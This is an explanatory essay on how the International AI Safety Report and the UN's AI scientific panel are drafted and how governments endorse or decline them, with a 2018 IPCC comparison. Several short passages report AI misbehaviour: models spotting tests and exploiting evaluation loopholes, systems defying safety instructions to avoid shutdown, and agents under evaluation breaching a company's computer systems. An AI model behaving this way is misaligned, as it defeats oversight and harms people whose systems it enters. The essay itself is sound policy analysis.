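# Why States Endorse or Decline Joint International Reports on Advanced AI Risk, and What the Reports Do for Later Agreements

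## The reports, the summits and the UN panel

A joint international assessment of AI risk is a report that independent experts write under a mandate from several governments. The experts review existing research on what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well known safeguards work, and record where researchers agree and disagree. They do not run new experiments or draft rules. There are two such efforts. Governments asked for the first, the International AI Safety Report, at a British summit in November 2023. The second comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, whose 40 experts the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Most states take part in this work in some form, but some have declined. How much that choice matters depends largely on how the reports affect any later agreements between states on AI.

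These assessments differ from declarations and treaties. In a declaration, governments jointly state what they believe or intend, without taking on legal duties. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Researchers, not diplomats, write the assessments, which contain no promises or duties, so a government that backs one makes no commitment about its own conduct.

AI companies also publish accounts of the risks of their products. According to UN News (2026), they conduct many of the safety assessments themselves. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. A company knows things about its models that no outsider does, but it has a conflict of interest when it assesses them. Joint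 assessments avoid that conflict, though they still depend on the companies for some of their evidence, such as how criminals use AI in cyberattacks.

### The Bletchley mandate and the editions since

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day the governments present issued the Bletchley Declaration, committing to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. On the second day the summit's chair issued a statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), announcing that the countries represented had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the subject. The UK government wrote in its summary of the meeting that all of them "welcomed" the initiative. A government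 could support or welcome the making of such a report without committing to accept its findings.

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, to chair *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The report traces its mandate to 30 countries, the European Union and the UN, and names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as its inspiration. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but Bengio's writers decide the final text of their report after receiving comments from an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by states and international organisations.

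The British government promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a suitable long-term international home, according to its page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A year later they had apparently not found one. The secretariat of the 2026 edition still consisted of staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the British Crown owned the text.

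The British government published the first result, an interim report titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, on 17 May 2024. The report stated openly that experts disagreed about AI progress, with some expecting it to be slow and others extremely rapid, and about whether humanity might lose control of AI with catastrophic results. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, under the present title. About 100 experts worked on it, including nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.

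The International AI Safety Report's team introduced shorter "Key Updates" because the field was evolving too quickly for a single annual report, according to a press release carried by PR Newswire (*Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The first, on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on 25 November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become between three and eight times as long from one annual edition to the next.

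The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's briefing *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the first edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. They did so partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work. They list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers.

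No later edition or Key Update seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, still cites the February text. If none did appear, the team issued no short updates in autumn 2026, although it had thought them necessary a year earlier.

### The summits

Bengio's team has timed each main edition for one of a series of international summits on AI:

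- **Bletchley Park, November 2023** (AI Safety Summit). Governments issued the Bletchley Declaration and agreed to support the report.
- **Seoul, May 2024** (AI Seoul Summit). Governments received the interim report.
- **Paris, February 2025** (AI Action Summit). The first full edition was ready a few days beforehand.
- **New Delhi, February 2026** (AI Impact Summit). The second edition came out about two weeks earlier, so as to inform the discussions.

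The summits' official title did not include the word "safety" after the first meeting. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss president announced at New Delhi that Switzerland would hold the next summit, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and describes the meeting as the fifth in the series.

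### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN Panel grew out of a recommendation by an earlier advisory body to the UN Secretary-General. According to Minkara (2026) of the UN Information Center in Washington, that body spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussion of AI and concluded that the discussion needed a factual, scientific basis. The General Assembly created the UN Panel on 26 August 2025, by resolution 79/325, and voted in February 2026 to appoint its 40 members, whose term runs until February 2029. The members, two of whom come from the United States and two from China, serve in a personal capacity and not as delegates. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines. The UN Panel's mandate is wider than that of the International AI Safety Report in that it covers the opportunities and general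 impacts of AI as well as the risks, but it is limited to the non-military domain. Members must report to the General Assembly every year and can add "thematic briefs" on emerging issues. The UN does not review or approve their findings. The UN Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the members' term began, and expects to deliver its first comprehensive report in 2027.

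The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all UN member states that receives the UN Panel's reports. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, which left delegates five days to read the *Preliminary Report*. According to the UN Panel, the second session will take place in New York in May 2027, a month before the Swiss summit. The Dialogue and the summits are separate processes, although Geneva will have hosted both. The UN convenes the Dialogue, while a different national government hosts each summit.

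### What the two groups of experts found

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can perform many kinds of tasks) into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. They write that real-world evidence is growing for several of these risks. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that malicious actors and groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions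 have begun to write some practices into law.

The UN Panel's July report covers much of the same ground and is, if anything, blunter. Its members write that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The UN Panel also gives much more space to harms that are already widespread, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and chatbots that reinforce whatever a user believes. Researchers have linked such chatbots to severe mental health incidents and some deaths. The panel treats the concentration of AI as a risk in its own right. By the estimates it cites, the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI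 supercomputers and China has 15%, and most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

The two groups overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both members of the UN Panel, were also senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Both groups also summarise other people's research, so a weakness in that research would presumably show up in both reports.

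In September the UN Panel went further, in its first thematic brief. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Agents are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Panel's members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

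### The evidence dilemma

Both groups describe the position of governments as an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They warn that governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The UN Panel emphasizes the danger of waiting, because by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the decisions that needed it.

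Acting early and waiting both carry real dangers. UN News counts more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, and reports that hardly anyone has tested whether they work. The Hugging Face breach illustrates the danger of waiting. Researchers had warned for years that the three conditions might coincide, but proof that this could happen outside a laboratory came only with the breach. The companies that added safeguards against biological misuse faced the same choice on a smaller scale, and they acted on a risk they had failed to rule out, without waiting for proof.

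A joint assessment can help many governments learn of a finding sooner and judge how firm it is, though it cannot make the evidence itself emerge sooner. This help matters most for the many states with no means of testing frontier models themselves.

Both groups leave governments to decide what to do about the findings. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the UN Panel calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The UN Panel's members come a little close to prescribing policy when they write that realising the benefits of AI "requires good governance" and that protecting vulnerable people takes dedicated investments and policies, but they do not say which law or institution would achieve these aims.

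UN officials have been less reserved. At the launch of the *Preliminary Report*, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). On 23 November 2026, at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, outside the main series, he called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Accounts of the request differ slightly. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged states to develop the framework within a year, while the UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reported that he asked them to begin discussions on one.

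## What it means for a state to endorse a report

Press releases and news articles loosely use a few verbs for what a government does with one of these reports. In May 2024 the UK government announced the interim report as research "supported by over 30 nations". The press release for the 2026 edition, carried by PR Newswire, described the report as "backed by" the nominees on its Expert Advisory Panel. Harry Booth's TIME article from the same day, *U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report* (2026), described the countries and organisations themselves as backing it, and the United States as declining to "sign".

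Endorsement, in the broad sense, is any public act by which a state lends its name to a report. These acts vary widely in weight, partly because a government can endorse different things. It can endorse the process, agreeing that suitable experts examined a worthwhile question in an acceptable way. It can endorse the findings, accepting them as true or at least as the best account available. Or it can endorse a policy that it thinks follows from the findings. A government can endorse any one of these without endorsing the others. It might think the experts were well chosen but their conclusions wrong, or accept that AI models can help novices build biological weapons and still oppose any law on the subject.

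The International AI Safety Report omits policy recommendations by design. The rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), already required neutrality on policy issues. A government that endorses the report therefore endorses at most its process and findings, and has to supply any policy itself.

### The acts and what each commits a state to

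| Act | What the state commits itself to | What it endorses |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning a report | Having experts study the question | Process |
| Paying for the secretariat | Money and staff, for as long as it has promised them | Process |
| Nominating a panel member | Someone's time to read and discuss drafts | Process |
| Commenting on drafts | Nothing further | Nothing, strictly |
| Letting its name appear | Public association with the making of the report | Process |
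| Writing a foreword | Whatever the minister writes | Process, often some findings, occasionally a policy |
| "Welcoming" it in a declaration | Approval of whatever the sentence names | Process or findings, depending on the sentence |
| "Noting" it in a declaration | Acknowledging that the report exists | Nothing |
| Voting to appoint the authors | Accepting these experts as the ones who will report | Process |
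| Promoting it at home | Telling its own public what the experts found | Some findings, in practice |

A government that commissions a report cannot be agreeing with its contents, because the text doesn't exist yet. Funding the secretariat costs far more, but it doesn't amount to agreement with the findings either. Britain spends the most on the *International AI Safety Report*, and its staff recruit the writers on the chair's behalf, collect the panel's comments and coordinate the edits. But the UK government states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first full edition. Bengio (2025) wrote in a foreword to that edition that it was important to him that Britain had agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

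Nominating someone to the panel can mean different things, depending on whom a government picks. The July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice includes a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences for China, the chief technology officer of Sony Group for Japan and an adviser in the European AI Office for the EU. The United States nominated Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. A government can easily distance itself from what a professor or a company executive says about a draft, but it would find it harder to do so if the comments came from one of its own lawyers.

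Under the same notice, the panel "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This is the nearest thing to a duty in any of the published documents, but it falls on the panel's members rather than on the governments that chose them, and the notice sets no consequence for ignoring it.

Of the ways a state can take part in a report, commenting commits it to the least, although silence can be awkward. Under the 2024 rules, members who still disagreed with the near-final text could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's interim report has a section headed "Differing views", while the contents pages of the two full editions list no such section. The lack of a recorded dissent does not mean that a nominee agreed with the text, since members may not press a point for many reasons, and the chair could overrule them.

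Forewords are more revealing, because in them ministers speak for their governments. Each main edition opens with words from a British minister and a minister of the country hosting the next summit: South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. They mostly praise the process. But in 2025 the French and British ministers also wrote that "there will be no adoption of this technology without safety", which is a claim about the world and comes close to a policy. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further in the 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues). He accepted one of its central findings, that the frameworks for managing AI risk are still immature, and added that fair access to computing power and data is essential. This addition was India's own policy, as the report recommends none.

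Like commissioning a report, voting to appoint the experts who will write it happens before there are any findings. A state that voted for the UN Panel's members in the General Assembly accepted the experts and their mandate, but could not know what they would write. Having a national on the panel is an even weaker sign of endorsement. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank that follows UN negotiations, lists members from Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, among others. The two Americans sit on the panel although their government voted against the appointments.

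A government is most likely to adopt a report's findings as its own when it promotes the report at home. Britain published the executive summary of the first full edition in the six official languages of the UN, which spread the findings without comment. The Australian government's page on the 2026 edition names Australia's panel member and summarises the findings, then states that uncertainty about the future of AI "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt suitable risk management practices. That conclusion is mild, but it is Australia's own, and it goes beyond anything Australia took on by nominating a panel member.

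### The disclaimers

The front matter of each edition contains a disclaimer. In the interim report of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025, it states that the report "does not represent the views of" the chair, any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or any government that supported its development. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) used the same words that October. Read literally, the disclaimer is odd, because Bengio, the chair, has ultimate responsibility for a report that it says does not represent his views.

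Six weeks later, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) softened the sentence to say that the text "does not necessarily represent" those views, and the 2026 edition keeps the new wording. The change makes the sentence more believable but gives governments slightly less protection, because the text might now be the view of a supporting government, which the old wording ruled out.

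The team had meanwhile added a different protection for governments. In the January 2025 edition, the description of the panel states only who nominated it. From October 2025 onwards, it states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. By February 2026, a listed government could therefore point to both of these statements, as well as one that the text did not necessarily represent the government's own views.

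A careful reader of these disclaimers will not assume that a government endorses everything in the report, but someone who sees only a headline might. Governments don't always want to prevent that assumption. Britain printed the stricter disclaimer in the interim report, but its press release for the same report counted more than 30 nations as supporters. Both statements can be true if "supported" refers to the process, but few readers of a press release would take it that way.

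### What the United States declined in 2026

The United States was on the panel for the first edition, with Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce as its nominee. That listing reflects a decision of the Biden administration, because the writers finished the text on 5 December 2024, although it was published in January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump returned to office. The July 2025 list has Warren in place of Khan, which suggests that the Trump administration was also willing to take part.

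The two Key Updates that autumn still described the panel as representing 30 countries. The United States is absent from the February 2026 edition, which is easy to overlook because the new front matter refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations". The list has 29 countries, and the EU, the OECD and the UN bring the total to 32. Bengio's website gives the figure as 29 nations.

Booth reported in TIME that Bengio confirmed the United States had declined to support the report, and said it had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to TIME's questions. The documents show only that the United States is no longer listed. We have only Bengio's word that the government chose this and did not simply leave a seat empty, though he was in a position to know. The lists offer some support for his account, because Australia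 and the Philippines, like the United States, had no nominee in July 2025, but both appear in the 2026 edition.

The word "sign" is puzzling, because no published rule provides for a signature. Under the 2024 rules, the chair and secretariat seek consensus among the panel's members, and the chair decides where they fail to agree. Members see a near-final version and may have their dissent noted, but neither they nor governments approve the text. These rules covered only the interim report and the first full edition, and were due for review before any further report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, which holds the rules and the membership list, shows only one update since first publication, a new membership list in July 2025. The second edition may have used the old rules, or new ones that the secretariat did not publish there. That edition's own account of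 the process describes reviewers giving feedback and writers using it "where appropriate", but no sign-off.

The United States cannot have refused to approve the findings or accept a policy, because nobody approves the findings and the report contains no policy. It could still decline smaller things, most likely the appearance of its name. The front matter of the January 2025 edition gave each nominee's name and institution beside the country. The 2026 edition lists only the countries and organisations, and refers readers to a website for the nominees' names. A government is therefore listed without a named expert whose opinions it could disown. The United States may also have declined to have a nominee listed as an author. The public catalogue entry for the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues lists the panel's nominees among the authors, and none of them is American. The United States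 also avoided any expectation that its nominee would promote the findings at home.

Probably the secretariat asked governments to confirm their listing before publication and the United States said no. This is a guess, but it fits the documents and would explain why Booth wrote "sign". The word is his paraphrase, not a quotation from Bengio, and a journalist could easily use it for agreeing to be listed.

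If that is right, the United States declined to be publicly associated with a process it had taken part in. Its comments may even have shaped the report, since the writers considered them along with everyone else's. The refusal removed nothing from the report. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT stayed in the writing group, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the industry reviewers. Under the 2024 rules a country joins the panel by nominating someone, so the United States could presumably rejoin the same way.

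Booth called the move "largely symbolic", which seems fair as far as the text is concerned. But it changed what readers can infer from the other names. When every country invited to Bletchley was on the list, a government could have been there out of habit. Now that one has declined without any visible penalty, the presence of the other 29, including China, looks a little more like a choice to be associated with the process, though it does not show that Beijing agrees with any of the findings.

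### "Welcome" or "note": the climate talks of 2018

Diplomats have argued over such verbs before, and in one case the states involved explained what they understood the words to mean. In December 2018, nearly 200 countries met in Katowice, Poland, for the annual UN climate conference. Two months earlier, the IPCC had published a special report on global warming of 1.5°C. According to the Bangladeshi news agency BSS, the report concluded that carbon dioxide emissions must fall by nearly half within 12 years to hold warming to that level.

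On the first Saturday of the conference, delegates in its scientific advisory body discussed how to acknowledge the report. Almost all of them wanted to "welcome" it, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. The body works by consensus, so four objections were enough to stop the rest. There was no ballot, although CNN (2018) reported that the four "voted against" welcoming the report. One article was wrongly titled *200 countries in climate summit 'welcome' scientific report*, although its text describes the refusal.

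The US State Department was willing to note the report and thank the scientists, but not to welcome it, "as that would denote endorsement of the report", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*. The department added that the United States had not endorsed the findings.

The case is useful because the United States had earlier cooperated on the same report. Meyer (2018) pointed out in *Science Group Deeply Alarmed by Efforts to Downplay IPCC Special Report* that governments themselves had requested it in the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement of 2015. The United States and the other three objectors had all joined in that decision. In October 2018, American and Saudi delegates also let the summary for policymakers through at the line-by-line approval session in South Korea. Yet in Katowice the American delegate said that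 accepting the report and approving its summary "does not imply endorsement" of the specific findings (quoted in REDD-Monitor, *A storm in a Katowice tea cup*, 2018).

The four states had approved the summary of the IPCC report sentence by sentence, but they objected to welcoming the report in Katowice, which would have involved them less closely in its contents. Their position makes more sense if endorsement depends on where a state speaks as well as on what it says. When delegates approve an IPCC summary, they agree that it fairly represents the scientists' report. The Katowice conference was a meeting of the parties to a climate treaty, and a report they welcomed there could become the benchmark for the emission cuts they were negotiating. The four states objected at the point where the findings might begin to work against their interests. REDD-Monitor noted that they included the world's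 three largest oil producers.

The conference settled the matter a week later. In its closing decision, 1/CP.24, the parties welcomed the "timely completion" of the report and invited one another to use the information in it. The majority kept the word "welcomed", but it applied only to the report's completion on time, so the objectors did not have to welcome the findings. The governments at Bletchley did something similar when they "welcomed" the initiative to produce a report on AI before the report was written.

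The compromise imposed no duty, since a party may decline an invitation, and it left the findings without a formal place in the negotiations. The advisory body took up the report again in Bonn in June 2019, where Saudi Arabia again resisted. It closed the item after thanking the scientists, without agreeing on what the findings required of governments. The IPCC's text did not change, and any government could still rely on it. For the four objectors, the main drawback was publicity. The dispute over one verb, in a technical session on a Saturday night, made news around the world, and far more people learned that the United States did not endorse the report than would have heard about its endorsement if it had accepted "welcome".

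## How the International AI Safety Report is drafted

Governments do not approve the text of the International AI Safety Report. Their nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel comment on drafts, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, then decides what to publish, so a government that objects to a sentence has to persuade him or his writers. By contrast, the states that refused to welcome the IPCC's report at Katowice had already approved its summary.

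The rules that the UK government published in February 2024 give the Bletchley countries a much smaller role in writing the report than Bengio described the same day. In *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government press release that introduced the panel, he said that these countries "will all have a hand in its writing".

### The rules of February 2024

Under these rules, the chair holds most of the authority. He makes the final decision on the report's scope, who joins the writing group, and the content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints the senior advisers, established researchers who guide the writers. The rules include no procedure for choosing or replacing a chair.

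Work on the report starts with defining its scope. In his foreword to the interim report, which the UK government published, Bengio thanked the panel for shaping the scope and later commenting on the full draft. The panel should meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair, and its members give their feedback at these meetings.

The secretariat in the UK's AI institute collects comments and coordinates edits. It also asks governments for nominees, convenes the panel, and advises Bengio on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. These are supporting tasks, but they leave room for judgement. For example, whoever condenses thirty sets of comments has some influence over which ones the writers notice.

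Companies now review the report too. Bengio kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, according to his note in the text published by the UK government, and then invited them to submit evidence for the next one. Fourteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Zhipu, are thanked for reviewing the January 2025 edition, also published by the UK government. For 2026 the number rose to 18, with OpenAI added and no Chinese company on the list.

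Bengio and colleagues describe how the 2026 edition is reviewed. Outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then prepare a consolidated draft for the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society, so a government's nominee and a reviewer from Google DeepMind comment on the same draft.

When panel members disagree about the content, Bengio and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus, and Bengio decides if that fails. A member who still objects to the near-final version cannot change it, but Bengio must offer to note the objection in a footnote or an appendix.

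Many disputes probably don't get that far because another rule requires the writers to state where experts agree and acknowledge where and why they disagree. When two nominees disagree and respectable researchers support each view, the writers can usually include both.

These rules were written only for the first report, and it is unclear whether they still apply. The UK government lists no revision, but it now directs readers to the report's own website, which may have one. Practice in 2026 mostly fits the old rules. Bengio still had ultimate responsibility, and the Crown still owned the copyright, although the rule on Crown ownership had covered only the first two publications. The 2026 edition's account of its process includes no dispute procedure or offer to print dissents, but the account is short, so the team may have left them out.

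The team probably kept using the old rules without formally renewing them. It had never applied them very literally. They provide for nominees from the Bletchley nations and the UN, yet the OECD had a member on the panel by January 2025. But unless someone adopted new rules, a nominee who wanted to print a dissent in 2026 was relying on a rule that had formally expired.

### A contested sentence about loss of control

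Experts who worked on the first report disagreed about loss of control. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the panel, said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that some thought it could happen soon and others thought it could be decades away. The sentence and both countries in the example below are invented, and the procedure combines the 2024 rules with the 2026 order of review.

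1. Country A, home to several large AI companies, wants the report to leave out loss of control altogether. Its nominee argues for this when the panel discusses the scope. Bengio keeps the topic in.
2. A writer drafts the sentence "AI systems could escape human control within ten years." An outside specialist replies that this rests on little more than opinion. The writer changes it to "Some experts believe that AI systems could escape human control within ten years." No government has seen either version.
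3. The consolidated draft reaches the panel. Country A's nominee asks the writers to delete the sentence as speculation, while country B's nominee wants it to sound more urgent. The writers consider both requests and accept neither. But country A's nominee also cites researchers who expect no such event for decades, and the writers add, "Others consider this decades away or implausible."
4. Country A still wants the sentence gone. Bengio and the secretariat look for wording that everyone can accept and don't find it. Bengio keeps the sentence.
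5. Country A's nominee reads the near-final version and asks for a footnote recording the objection. The footnote goes in, and the sentence stays as it was.
6. The report comes out. Country A could not block or delay it. If it doesn't want to be associated with the result, it can try to have its name left off the list, as the United States apparently did in 2026.

Country A changed the text once, at the third step, by presenting evidence. It would have had no basis in the rules for objecting that the sentence would hurt its companies. More than 160 UN member states have no nominee, so they would not have had even this chance to change the text.

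The first step deserves more suspicion than the others. If country A had succeeded there, it would have removed an entire topic, with no footnote to disclose the removal. The rules do not require anyone to publish the panel's comments or the writers' replies, so outsiders cannot check how often governments get the changes they want, or on what grounds.

In The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, said that the report's writers had no obligation to accept feedback from industry or government. He recalled that one "very prominent AI organization" disliked a paragraph and failed to get it changed. This is good evidence that the writers could refuse companies, but nobody seems to have publicly described a similar case involving a government.

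### The dissents in print

The interim report of May 2024 contains two dissents, both from Seoighe. In the first, he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He granted that the report described the future of AI as open, but feared that its language would make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would take the report less seriously as a result.

In his second dissent, which was about omissions, he asked that later reports assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and cover regulatory approaches that could reduce such risks. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments, which organisations can carry out before they build or deploy a system, and called the lack of this discussion a significant omission.

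Ireland got at least part of what it asked for. When the full edition came out in January 2025, Seoighe told Silicon Republic that Irish experts had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had addressed this in later versions. Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had also joined the project, and the edition lists her as a senior adviser. In the interview, Seoighe did not repeat his earlier complaint about the tone and said the report was meant to examine what could go wrong.

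A nominee who loses an argument over one edition can record the objection and do better in the next. Ireland may have succeeded partly because it asked for more material, which writers can add without giving up anything they have already written.

Neither full edition has a section for dissents. The rules also allow dissents in footnotes, which a table of contents would not show, but no panel member's objection to either edition seems to have attracted public notice. The nominees may have been satisfied, or may have found little to dissent from in a text that already sets out both sides of most disputes. A printed dissent is also politically awkward, because it shows everyone which country objected and to what. The United States distanced itself from the report by leaving the list in 2026, which did not require it to name any sentence it disagreed with.

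### What changed in 2026

Planning for the second edition ran from February to July 2025. Bengio appointed two advisers for this phase, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had been lead writer and scientific lead of the first edition. The main result of the planning was the narrower focus on "emerging risks". Bengio wrote in his foreword that he made the change after "extensive consultation", but he did not name the people he consulted.

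Besides wanting to avoid overlap with the UN Panel, Bengio and colleagues justify the focus on the frontier of AI capabilities by arguing that uncertainty is especially high there, which makes a careful review of the evidence most useful. They cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments stressed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. The quotation is fair but selective because, as they acknowledge, the declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

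The tables of contents of the January 2025 and 2026 editions show that, besides bias, copyright and the other topics the writers mention dropping, the 2026 edition also dropped the sections on market concentration and on the global divide in AI research and development. It added a section on risks to human autonomy. Bengio had written in 2024 that he wanted the next report to say more about the "AI Divide", meaning unequal opportunity to benefit from AI. The interim report already had a section on the divide, and so did the January 2025 edition.

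Governments therefore cannot count on keeping in the next edition what they gained in the last. Ireland had pressed for more on societal impacts and human rights. Seoighe praised the response, but a year later the writers left most of those broader concerns to other bodies. The dispute rule gives members little help against such a change, because it is easier to dissent from a sentence than from a decision about the report's purpose.

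The UN Panel was also a largely theoretical alternative at the time, since it had no members until the month the 2026 edition came out. It has since taken up some of the dropped topics. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists environmental implications and human rights among the seven headings of the panel's July report. Bias and copyright are not among them, though they may come up under a broader heading.

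The other large change was the use of forecasts. Bengio wanted policymakers to see the range of possible outcomes despite the uncertainty, so the writers drew on new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. In their summary, AI progress up to 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

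A set of scenarios can hold up better than a description of the latest models when AI advances unexpectedly, as it did before the first edition came out. In the weeks between the end of writing and publication, OpenAI announced early results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note advising readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. He admitted that he had been among the experts who thought one of these results was still out of reach.

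Forecasts are easier to dispute than published experiments. The OECD supplied some of the research and had a nominee on the panel that reviewed the draft. This conflict of interest seems minor, since the panel could only advise.

### One host, and no permanent home

Britain commissioned the report "as host of the Summit", as its technology secretary, Kyle (2025), explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The arrangement was meant to be temporary, but signs of it appear throughout the project. The interim report and the first full edition have serial numbers from a British ministry's research series, and the contact address for the 2026 edition is still at that ministry. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, listed the interim report among its own "products", next to a software library for testing models.

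Outsiders have taken the report to be the U.K. government's own. Ali called the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report" in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, which appeared on the website of a university whose own researchers had worked on that edition. A foreign ministry that wanted to ignore the findings could easily describe the report the same way.

Reliance on one host also exposes the report to changes in that host's politics. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with a leading role but argues that its policy has since changed sharply. Between the two full editions, the institute that houses the secretariat replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the report dropped bias as a topic. No public evidence connects the two changes, and Bengio gave other reasons for the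 narrower scope. But while the comments on drafts stay private, he can do little to reassure anyone who suspects a connection.

Those who produce the report reply that the writers had full discretion over its content. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers in 2026, told The AI Policy Podcast that the secretariat was "just responsible for delivery", that Mila, Bengio's research institute, held the writers' contracts, and that the writing team and ultimately Bengio decided the content. Mila's share of the secretariat has also grown, from one named person in the interim report to two in the first full edition and five in the second, alongside nine from the British institute. Crown ownership of the text matters less than it sounds, because an open licence lets anyone copy and adapt it with acknowledgement.

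This reply is convincing on who wrote the text. No one has identified any finding that Britain inserted or removed, and the British government would have found it hard to pressure a hundred researchers without any of them complaining. But the reply does not address two other powers Britain has had. Britain chose the first chair, who then made the final decisions on everything else. It could also stop supporting the secretariat, which would probably interrupt the series even if every writer wanted to continue.

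A permanent home would reduce this dependence. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat was to explore options for later reports and aim to announce a plan before the first full edition came out. The plan was to keep the existing arrangement for the time being, with Bengio as chair for 2025. According to the UK government's press release for that edition, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, discussions in several forums would inform the choice of a permanent home, but Britain was still the host a year later. The forums included the Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links national testing bodies, and the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

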